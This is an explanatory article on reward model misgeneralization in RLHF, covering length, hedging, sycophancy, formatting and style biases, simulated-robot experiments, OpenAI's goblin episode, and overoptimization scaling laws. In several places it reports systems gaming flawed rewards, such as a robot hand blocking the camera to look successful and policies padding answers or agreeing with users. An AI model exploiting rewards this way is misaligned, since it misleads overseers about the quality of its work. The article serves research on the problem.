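# Reward model misgeneralization: how reward models learn the wrong features from correct labels

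## What is reward model misgeneralization, and why do correct labels not prevent it?

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer. Developers train it on comparisons in which people marked the better of two answers, then use its scores to train a language model. Reward model misgeneralization occurs when the reward model fits those comparisons well but scores new kinds of answers wrongly. This can happen even when every comparison is correct, because the reward model can learn a property that merely accompanied the better answers, such as length, and keep rewarding it in answers it does not improve.

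Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave an early argument for them. Nobody can write down a formula for success at most real tasks, but users can often judge a result once they see it. RLHF is now one of several training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how developers teach a model to follow instructions, then adjust it to human preferences, and also train it on problems whose answers a program can check. Reward models are used in the preference stage, where much of what matters is tone, format and other qualities that are hard to measure.

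### From comparisons to scores

RLHF has three steps: collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model on the reward model's scores.

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from the PRISM dataset in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that recent sources are worth checking. The user preferred the second answer, which had the right name and was also several times longer.

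To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(y) is the score of answer y, and σ converts any number into a probability. Two equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The reward model itself is typically a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training adjusts it to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all pairs:

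loss = −log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

The loss is 0.693 when the two answers score the same, 0.127 when the better answer scores 2 higher, and 2.127 when the worse one scores 2 higher. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, not on why one answer was better.

In the last step the language model, which the literature calls the policy, learns to produce answers with high scores. The usual objective is to maximize

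average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, π is the policy, π_ref is the model as it stood before this step, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. The number τ sets the price of moving. Developers pay that price because r is only a proxy reward, an estimate of what people actually want from an answer (the true reward), and a policy that moves too far may exploit the errors in the estimate.

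### Three neighboring failures

Several other problems in RLHF can cause similar symptoms. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) sorts them by the step at which they arise.

The labels may be wrong. Casper and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like progress. In such a case, the reward model may accurately reproduce mistaken judgments.

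Honest labels may also not fit any single reward function, because people differ and the same person's preferences change with context. In three well-known RLHF projects, annotators agreed with each other or with researchers 63% to 77% of the time. A single reward function fitted to such data tends to reflect the majority's preferences.

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when its rewards are correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot, which also achieved the intended goal. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and was penalized repeatedly.

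Reward model misgeneralization occurs when the labels are correct and a suitable reward function exists, but training produces a different one. Shah and colleagues describe the same logic for policies, which come one step later in the pipeline. Two functions perform equally well on the training data but differ elsewhere, which is called underspecification. Which one training produces depends on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies (its inductive bias) and on chance, such as the random numbers training starts from.

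### A worked example

Suppose a reward model has only two features to work with:

reward = a · quality + b · length

Suppose also that in every training pair the better answer is exactly one unit better and one unit longer, and that every label is correct. The difference in score is then a + b in every pair, so the loss depends only on that sum. Three reward models with a + b = 2 fit the data equally well, but they score the answers differently in a pair unlike any in training: a short correct answer (quality 1, length 0) and a long wrong one (quality 0, length 3).

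| (a, b) | Training loss | Score of short correct answer | Score of long wrong answer | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.127 | 2 | 0 | right |
| (1, 1) | 0.127 | 1 | 3 | wrong |
| (0, 2) | 0.127 | 0 | 6 | wrong |

Length is a spurious feature here because it accompanies good answers in the training data without making them good. The reward model can fail even if it relies only partly on length. The long wrong answer gets the higher reward whenever 3b exceeds a, so with a + b = 2, any b above 0.5 is enough.

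A million more pairs of the same kind would still constrain only the sum. Liu and colleagues state that, in general, comparisons for linear reward models identify only the weight directions that affect reward differences within the pairs. A held-out test set from the same source cannot distinguish the three models either, because they all rank every pair in it correctly.

Standard training won't necessarily find (2, 0). It follows the slope of the loss, which is the same for a and b, so if both weights start at zero, they rise together to (1, 1). A penalty on large weights also leads to (1, 1), because an equal split has the smallest sum of squares among all pairs of weights with a given sum. Adding pairs of equally long answers would help by raising a, but it would not lower b. Lowering b requires pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

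The error then passes into the policy. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the two test answers start out equally likely and τ = 1. Under (2, 0), the short correct answer ends up about 7.4 times as likely as the long wrong one. Under (1, 1), the long wrong answer ends up about 7.4 times as likely as the short correct one, and with τ = 0.5 it ends up about 55 times as likely.

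*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) generalizes this by modeling the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious part. If the two parts correlate differently in deployment than in the preference data, optimization can shift the policy toward answers that score high on the spurious part but are no more acceptable. The paper constructs a small example in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training.

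### When ambiguity does harm

Some ambiguities in a reward model don't matter. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the loss and the rankings stay the same. The best policy also stays the same, because the constant cancels in the rescaling. Comparisons can't determine this constant. They also can't distinguish (2, 0) from (1, 1) in the training data, but that ambiguity matters because the two give different rankings off distribution, on inputs unlike those in training.

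Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turned this distinction into a formal test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that would produce the same data as the true one also give the same result in that use. For several kinds of data, they worked out which reward functions even an infinite amount could not rule out. They used a general setting in which an agent moves through a series of states and a person compares stretches of its behavior.

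Perfect comparison labels carry less information about the reward function than labels with a certain kind of noise. If people make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and judge every possible pair many times, the frequency of their mistakes shows how large each difference in reward is. The data then determine the reward function completely, except for transitions that cannot happen in that environment. If people never make mistakes, the data show only the order of their preferences. Knowing that someone ranks A over B over C, for example, does not tell us whether they would prefer B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. An order may therefore not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

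Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that these results are idealized, since real datasets are finite and real people do not err according to a formula. The exception for impossible transitions still matters, because a reward model may move to an environment where previously unreachable situations occur. The old data does not constrain its scores there, so they will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias. For some other kinds of data, such as expert demonstrations, Skalse and colleagues proved that even a change in the odds of actions leading to the same states as before can be enough to leave the learned reward for those actions completely unconstrained. That proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to.

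Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that infinite data "from the right distribution" would be enough to learn the correct reward function, given a large enough model. This is consistent with the worked example, whose pairs are not from the right distribution because they never compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out a similar problem inside the reward model, where several internal representations can fit the same observations unless the data single out the non-spurious variables behind an answer.

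### Causal confusion in simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) reported the first systematic experiments on the problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Causal confusion means relying on something that correlates with an outcome instead of what causes it. The researchers used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They computed the preference labels from each task's known true reward, so the labels in the main experiment were correct by construction. They fitted a small neural network to 52,326 preference pairs, trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and compared the two policies.

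| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues found that in all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one (45.0 versus 3.4 in Reacher). A failure of reinforcement learning to find the behavior with the highest learned reward therefore does not explain the bad policies.

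In the feeding robot's training data, nearly all runs approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth (positive in front of the face, negative behind it) fell as the robot did better. The reward model learned "lower is better" instead of "closer to zero is better", so the robot moved the spoon toward the patient's head and then behind it. In Reacher, fast-moving joints were slightly associated with high reward in the training data, and the arm folded up and spun.

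Joint speed and joint angle do not affect the true reward in Reacher. When the researchers removed such distractor features from the reward model's input, performance improved drastically, almost in proportion to the number removed. This did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading pattern involved the spoon's position, which does matter to the true reward. Removing irrelevant inputs is therefore at best a partial remedy, even when we know which inputs are irrelevant.

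Noise in the labels made the policies worse even though test accuracy stayed high, and some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than others with 98.5%. In the feeding task, hiding the food particles from the reward model cut the success rate from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward reached 99% without that information. In the itch-scratching task, more data, a larger network and the removal of distractors helped little. Performance improved markedly only when the researchers supplied a ready-made feature recording whether the robot had scratched.

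The study is limited evidence about language models because the networks were tiny and the agents were simulated robots. The researchers also chose the three tasks because they exhibit the failure, so we can't use the results to estimate how common it is. The study does show that a reward model can have correct labels, plentiful data and high test accuracy and still learn a reward that is useless to optimize. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) traces a related weakness, unstable preferences in reward models, to over-reliance on unstable features. People who train language models also often complain of length bias.

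### Tractable or fundamental?

Casper and colleagues list misgeneralization "even from correctly-labeled training data" as a separate problem from reward hacking, in which a policy exploits an imperfect reward. Citing Skalse and colleagues, they argue that many reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with infinite data. They add that reward models can base their scores on accidental features of the environment, and that they generalize poorly off distribution, as Tien and colleagues found. Some learned rewards also fail when researchers use them to train a new agent from scratch.

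The survey calls a problem "tractable" if better methods within RLHF could reasonably deal with it, and "fundamental" if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. The main text of the July 2023 version labels this problem "Tractable". In the September 2023 revision, the appendix that explains the labels lists it as "Fundamental" and calls the case marginal. Casper and colleagues write there that better sampling of the training data can and should reduce the problem, but that no finite sample can perfectly represent a distribution with infinitely many possible inputs, and that the inputs in deployment will always differ from those in training and evaluation. They give the same reasons, word for word, for the failure of policies that learn from perfectly correct rewards.

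## Which surface features do reward models reward by mistake?

Length is the feature that has been documented the longest. In the worked example above, it misled the reward model because the better answer in every training pair was also the longer one. Length and quality are much less closely correlated in real preference data, but reward models trained on such data still learned to score answers largely by length.

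### Length in early reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the effect on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack infers preferences from upvotes on technical forum answers. RLCD consists of dialogues in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse answers as instructed. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then a policy, starting from 7-billion-parameter Llama models. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

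Reward rose too. To measure how much of the rise came from length alone, the researchers sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared average reward within each bucket, where length can explain very little. Gains within buckets made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's figure may be higher because its starting model already wrote answers close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain by writing more.

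They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The formula's reward peaks when an answer reaches a target length L, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models imitating human annotators judged the comparisons and may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than training on the formula (141 tokens against 118), but the longer answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding and pushed it toward more descriptive answers.

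The preference data favored longer answers only slightly, as the second column below shows. The researchers also tried balancing the data by discarding pairs until the longer and shorter answers won equally often for each size of length gap.

| Dataset | Labels that favor the longer answer | Reward model accuracy, before and after balancing | Correlation of reward with length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
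| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5%, 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0%, 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0%, 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 |

Each correlation is calculated across eight answers to the same prompt. A value of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in reward, although "longer is better" predicts the WebGPT labels only slightly better than chance. To see how a weak pattern became a strong one, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference in score stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the model was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, whether or not that matched the label. A small set of easy pairs may therefore have shaped the scores more than all the rest.

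Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but the resulting reward model did worse than a rule of always choosing the longer answer. It had apparently learned almost nothing in place of length. Balancing worked better on Stack, where a policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote much shorter answers than the standard policy (148 tokens against 257) and still beat it in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation. On WebGPT, it worked better to add pairs in which even a poor answer to the prompt was ranked above a good answer to a different prompt. The correlation fell to 0.35 and accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%.

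The labels in these datasets are not guaranteed to be correct. Upvotes in particular may favor length directly, so reward models could have learned some of the bias from the labels. The amplification is harder to explain this way. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that reward also rose with length across 4,000 model outputs with Anthropic's widely used data on helpful and harmless answers.

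### Newer reward models can penalize length

Developers have since curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. To see whether this had worked, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models at or near the top of the public rankings and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. They took a set of grade-school math questions and generated three answers to each: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). They then counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

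| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa gets its 83.7% by picking the longer answer, not through any skill at math, since it performs at chance when the answers have similar lengths. The four newer models favor shorter answers, and AllenAI-Llama-8B loses 25 percentage points when the correct answer is wordy. These models scored wrong answers above correct ones, so their bias is a mistake even though penalizing padding can be reasonable. Fein and colleagues attribute the bias to overcorrection.

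Even for a single reward model, the relationship between length and score may vary by task. Skywork-Llama-8B penalized wordy math answers, but its scores correlated positively with length on RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning prompts (0.27, against 0.61 for DeBERTa). Some of that correlation may be justified if the longer answers there are better.

### When length is a merit

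People often prefer longer answers for good reasons. In the earlier PRISM example, the preferred answer about South Africa's president was longer partly because it included a warning that such facts go out of date. Singhal and colleagues grant that length can be a legitimate goal when it adds information. Fein and colleagues cite two later papers that develop this objection. Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well, and they distinguish an answer's desirability from the density of its information. Bu and colleagues (2025) observe that techniques for removing length bias often overcorrect and hurt performance.

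The objection is a reason not to treat every correlation between reward and length as an error, and not to aim for a reward model that ignores length. It has less force against a comparison that holds correctness fixed. Fein and colleagues use such a comparison to define their target, which is that extra words alone should not make a wrong answer win or a right one lose. The older DeBERTa model and the newer models all miss this target, but the older model errs in the opposite direction from the newer ones. Singhal's WebGPT results are more open to interpretation, because nobody measured how much useful information the additional words carried.

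### Hedging, agreement and answer order

Fein and colleagues looked for other biases in the same five models, mostly with questions from four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. To test hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. When they hedged only the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

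On multiple-choice math questions, the four newer models preferred the plain version of a correct answer to the hedged one more than 99% of the time. This preference would make sense if the models could tell that the answer was correct, but it held at that rate even when they could not. With few exceptions, they also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Training on such scores would reward a policy for sounding certain, whether or not its answer is likely to be correct.

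The researchers tested sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, by adding a suggested answer to questions that the reward model got right without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still favored it in between 24% of cases (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa). AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, did so in 58%. It also favored 99.6% of correct suggestions, so its tendency to agree would look like a strength in data where users are usually right.

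Answer order also affected accuracy. Moving the correct multiple-choice option between positions A and D made accuracy vary, with a standard deviation of up to 27.7 percentage points for DeBERTa and up to 17.2 for the newer models, though on some benchmarks accuracy barely changed. When the options appeared in a running sentence instead, DeBERTa did better if the correct one came last, while the newer models tended to do better if it came first. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap between first and last position was 24 points on math questions and zero on another benchmark.

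The last bias is for or against answers that resemble a particular language model's writing. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers to real user prompts and computed how probable each was under ten language models. They counted an answer as typical of one model if it was more probable under that model than under the others. Rewards correlated with typicality for every reward model, but weakly. The correlation was about 0.1 in absolute value on average and between 0.2 and 0.4 for particular language models, enough to explain 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings in those cases. A fairly simple correction reduced the biases for length, hedging and order, but those for sycophancy and model style were more complicated.

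### Lists, headings and bold type

Chat models tend to use lists, headings and bold type in their long answers, so longer answers are often more heavily formatted. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that varies both length and formatting. For most prompts, the team took a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, GPT-4o, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognizing which answer came from a stronger model. They then produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown, the markup behind lists and headings. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. In "normal" pairs both answers have the same style, in "easy" pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in "hard" pairs the incorrect answer does.

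Of the nearly 40 reward models in the study, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average. It ranked 89.0% of easy pairs correctly, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. On hard pairs in math and code it fell to 28.4% and 30.7%. Another reward model showed both problems that the benchmark targets when it scored three sentences about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

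The bias does not always favor elaborate answers. SOLAR, a chat model used as a reward model, scored 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones.

The hard pairs mix length with Markdown, so they can't show which of the two misleads a reward model. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated them in *SteerRM*. The six open reward models they tested again showed a wide gap, with 73% to 76% accuracy on normal pairs and 34% to 54% on hard ones. They then suppressed ten internal features that respond to Markdown symbols such as list markers and the asterisks for bold type. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on easy ones, which indicates that the models had been rewarding the symbols themselves. Training against such a model can push a policy to add more lists. Tone can also mislead a reward model. When Sun and colleagues added small marks of politeness to the worse answers in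 another test, one model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%.

### Judges that give reasons

Some reward models, called generative reward models, write out an analysis before naming the better answer. An ordinary chat model used this way is called an LLM judge. The analysis can show a bias that isn't visible in the verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who is upset about a presentation that went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic reply's bulleted list is easier to scan.

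Lai and colleagues measured how often judges reach the correct verdict without identifying the right reasons for it. Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reference rationale for each pair in three benchmarks, then checked whether the judge's own rationale identified the same decisive factors. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that failed this check.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
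|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained further on correct verdicts | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |

The accuracy of RRM-32B and the original Qwen3-14B differs by no more than 0.7 percentage points on any benchmark. But when Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with each of them, the policy's quality kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

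The third row is the most relevant to correct labels. Rewarding Qwen3-14B for correct verdicts without checking its reasons made those reasons worse. The smaller Qwen3-8B changed little under the same training, so the effect does not hold for every model. The percentages also depend heavily on Gemini-3-Pro, which both wrote the references and did the grading, although the researchers checked its grading against human annotators. A judge may have a sound reason that differs from the reference, and a written rationale may not reveal what produced the verdict.

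### Reworded and unfamiliar inputs

The tests above each start from a suspected feature. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models, three of them generative, more broadly. They changed benchmark questions and answers in 28 ways that should not affect how the answers rank. Some changes are natural, such as paraphrases, typos and translation into Spanish and back. Others are artificial, such as wrapping a text in quotation marks or adding the comment "# bad" after every line of both programs in a pair.

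The clearest case comes from the original RewardBench, where every correct math answer put its result in a typeset box and every incorrect one put it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the math, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so its high score had depended partly on the format. Newer benchmarks may have similar flaws. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used an automated search to find surface patterns that correlate with the labels in RewardBench 2, though these correlations don't prove that any reward model relies on the patterns.

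Large and small models, generative or not, suffered similar drops, and some changes pushed accuracy below chance. The ordinary reward model with the best original score lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes, which makes the benchmark a doubtful guide to which model is better. For a reward model that the researchers trained themselves in the standard way, average accuracy fell as follows:

| Type of prompt | Original | Changed | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
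|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Math and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

Wu and colleagues designed some of the changes to confuse reward models, so the paraphrasing column better shows the effect of ordinary variation in wording. The losses in that column are still substantial, although an automatic paraphrase may occasionally alter the meaning.

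In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at Scale AI (2023) tested reward models on familiar and unfamiliar prompts and answers. They measured accuracy and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Accuracy dropped more on unfamiliar answers than on unfamiliar prompts, though it dropped on both. This is a problem for RLHF, because training a policy changes its answers even if the prompts stay the same.

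*Generalization Analogies* (2023) used 69 tests in which a reward model was trained on one kind of data and evaluated on another. Reward models based on Llama did remarkably well even when the change was extreme, partly because they preferred text that a language model rates as likely, which was often the better answer. The same preference caused errors in tests designed to expose it. For instance, the reward models often failed when a prompt offered $100 for answering incorrectly. A reward model can therefore do well on unfamiliar data by relying on a spurious feature that happens to keep working.

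### Goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case from a commercial product involves an unexpected feature, the use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and staff traced much of it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

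The company then compared training answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same problems. One reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI had applied this signal only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The company suspects that the habit spread further when developers reused the model's own answers as training examples.

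OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and still showed the habit, so the company added an instruction against it to its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI did not explain in its post how it built the reward signal, which could have been a reward model trained on comparisons or a language model following a written description of the style. The case is therefore an example of a spurious reward in a major product, but not necessarily one learned from correct labels.

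## What goes wrong in training, and does combining several reward models help?

Training made goblins common in ChatGPT's responses because a policy produces more of whatever earns a high score, even when the score is wrong. In general, optimizing against a reward model makes its errors worse.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer is enough to favor answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 answers to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The errors average about zero across the 100 answers, but the reward model overrates the top-scoring one by about 2.5 on average. Choosing that answer is called best-of-n sampling, here with n = 100.

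Reinforcement learning also changes which answers the policy writes. If a reward model overrates lists, the policy writes more of them, until its answers no longer resemble those that people compared. The reward model has no training data on answers like these, and its errors go uncorrected unless developers collect new comparisons. The proxy reward then keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

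### Overoptimization without labeling errors

Measuring the true reward at every stage would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 preference pairs for training and testing proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. It always labeled the answer it scored higher as "better", so the labels contained no noise. The researchers then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

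One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). The best of 100 was a description of a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Results for single prompts are erratic, and with 30,000 answers the proxy picked a passable one about potholes. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell. Two formulas fit the curves well:

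best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and the distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model; α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where the gain is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. That is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. At d = 4 the gain is back to zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than before optimization. Halving β would double both the distance to the peak and the gain there. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

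Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, so a larger reward model mainly reduced the later decline in the gold score. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Going through the same data four times made no difference, unlike using four times as much data. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked like stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

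Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from length, and correcting for length did not stop overoptimization.

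### How much of the fall is misgeneralization?

Labeling errors explain none of the fall in these experiments. Simple random error in the proxy can't explain it either. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. With equal variances, that is half a point. Optimization then delivers less than the proxy promises, but it never makes the answers worse.

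Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. Their example is again length, which a reward model may keep rewarding past the point where it helps. They inferred the cause from the shape of the curves and did not identify the features that misled their proxies. Some of the proxies may also have been too small to reproduce the gold model's scores, which is a different problem from learning the wrong one of several functions that fit the training data. The experiment shows that overoptimization can occur with perfect labels, but not how much of it is due to misgeneralization.

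If the fall comes from leaving the training distribution, collecting new comparisons during training should reduce it. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance in k rounds, with a newly trained reward model in each, would add β · d · log k to the gold score. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and they did not test it.

### Answers still double in length

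The length growth that Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023 also occurs with current models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chat prompts against Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. On the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens while the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6.

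The policy had improved, but it did not need the additional text to improve. When the researchers scaled down each reward according to the answer's length relative to its group, the score reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens. The evidence of harm is clearer for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Standard training raised its Arena-Hard-Auto score but lowered its score on another chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, from 40.1 to 33.9, while its answers there grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

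### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

Combining several reward models might cancel out their mistakes if the models fit the same data but make different mistakes on new answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the article. The first two tasks used human preference pairs, and the third used factuality labels on individual examples.

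The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes. The five differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models in each group were nearly equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

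The reward models disagreed much more about optimized answers. The table shows what happened when one reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries and others scored its choice.

| Size of reward model | Random summary | Chosen summary, scored by the model that chose it | Scored by models with the same pretraining | Scored by models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
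| 770 million | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Between 20% and 26% of the apparent gain disappears when reward models with different pretraining score the selected answers, and this share is no smaller for the largest models than for the smallest. Reward models with the same pretraining agree more about the selected answers, so they probably share more mistakes. This dependence on pretraining is direct evidence of underspecification in language models, meaning that the preference data did not determine how to score the answers that optimization selects.

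### What an ensemble gains

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five and compared two kinds. In a pretraining ensemble, each member starts from a different pretrained model. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all members start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, so building one takes much less compute.

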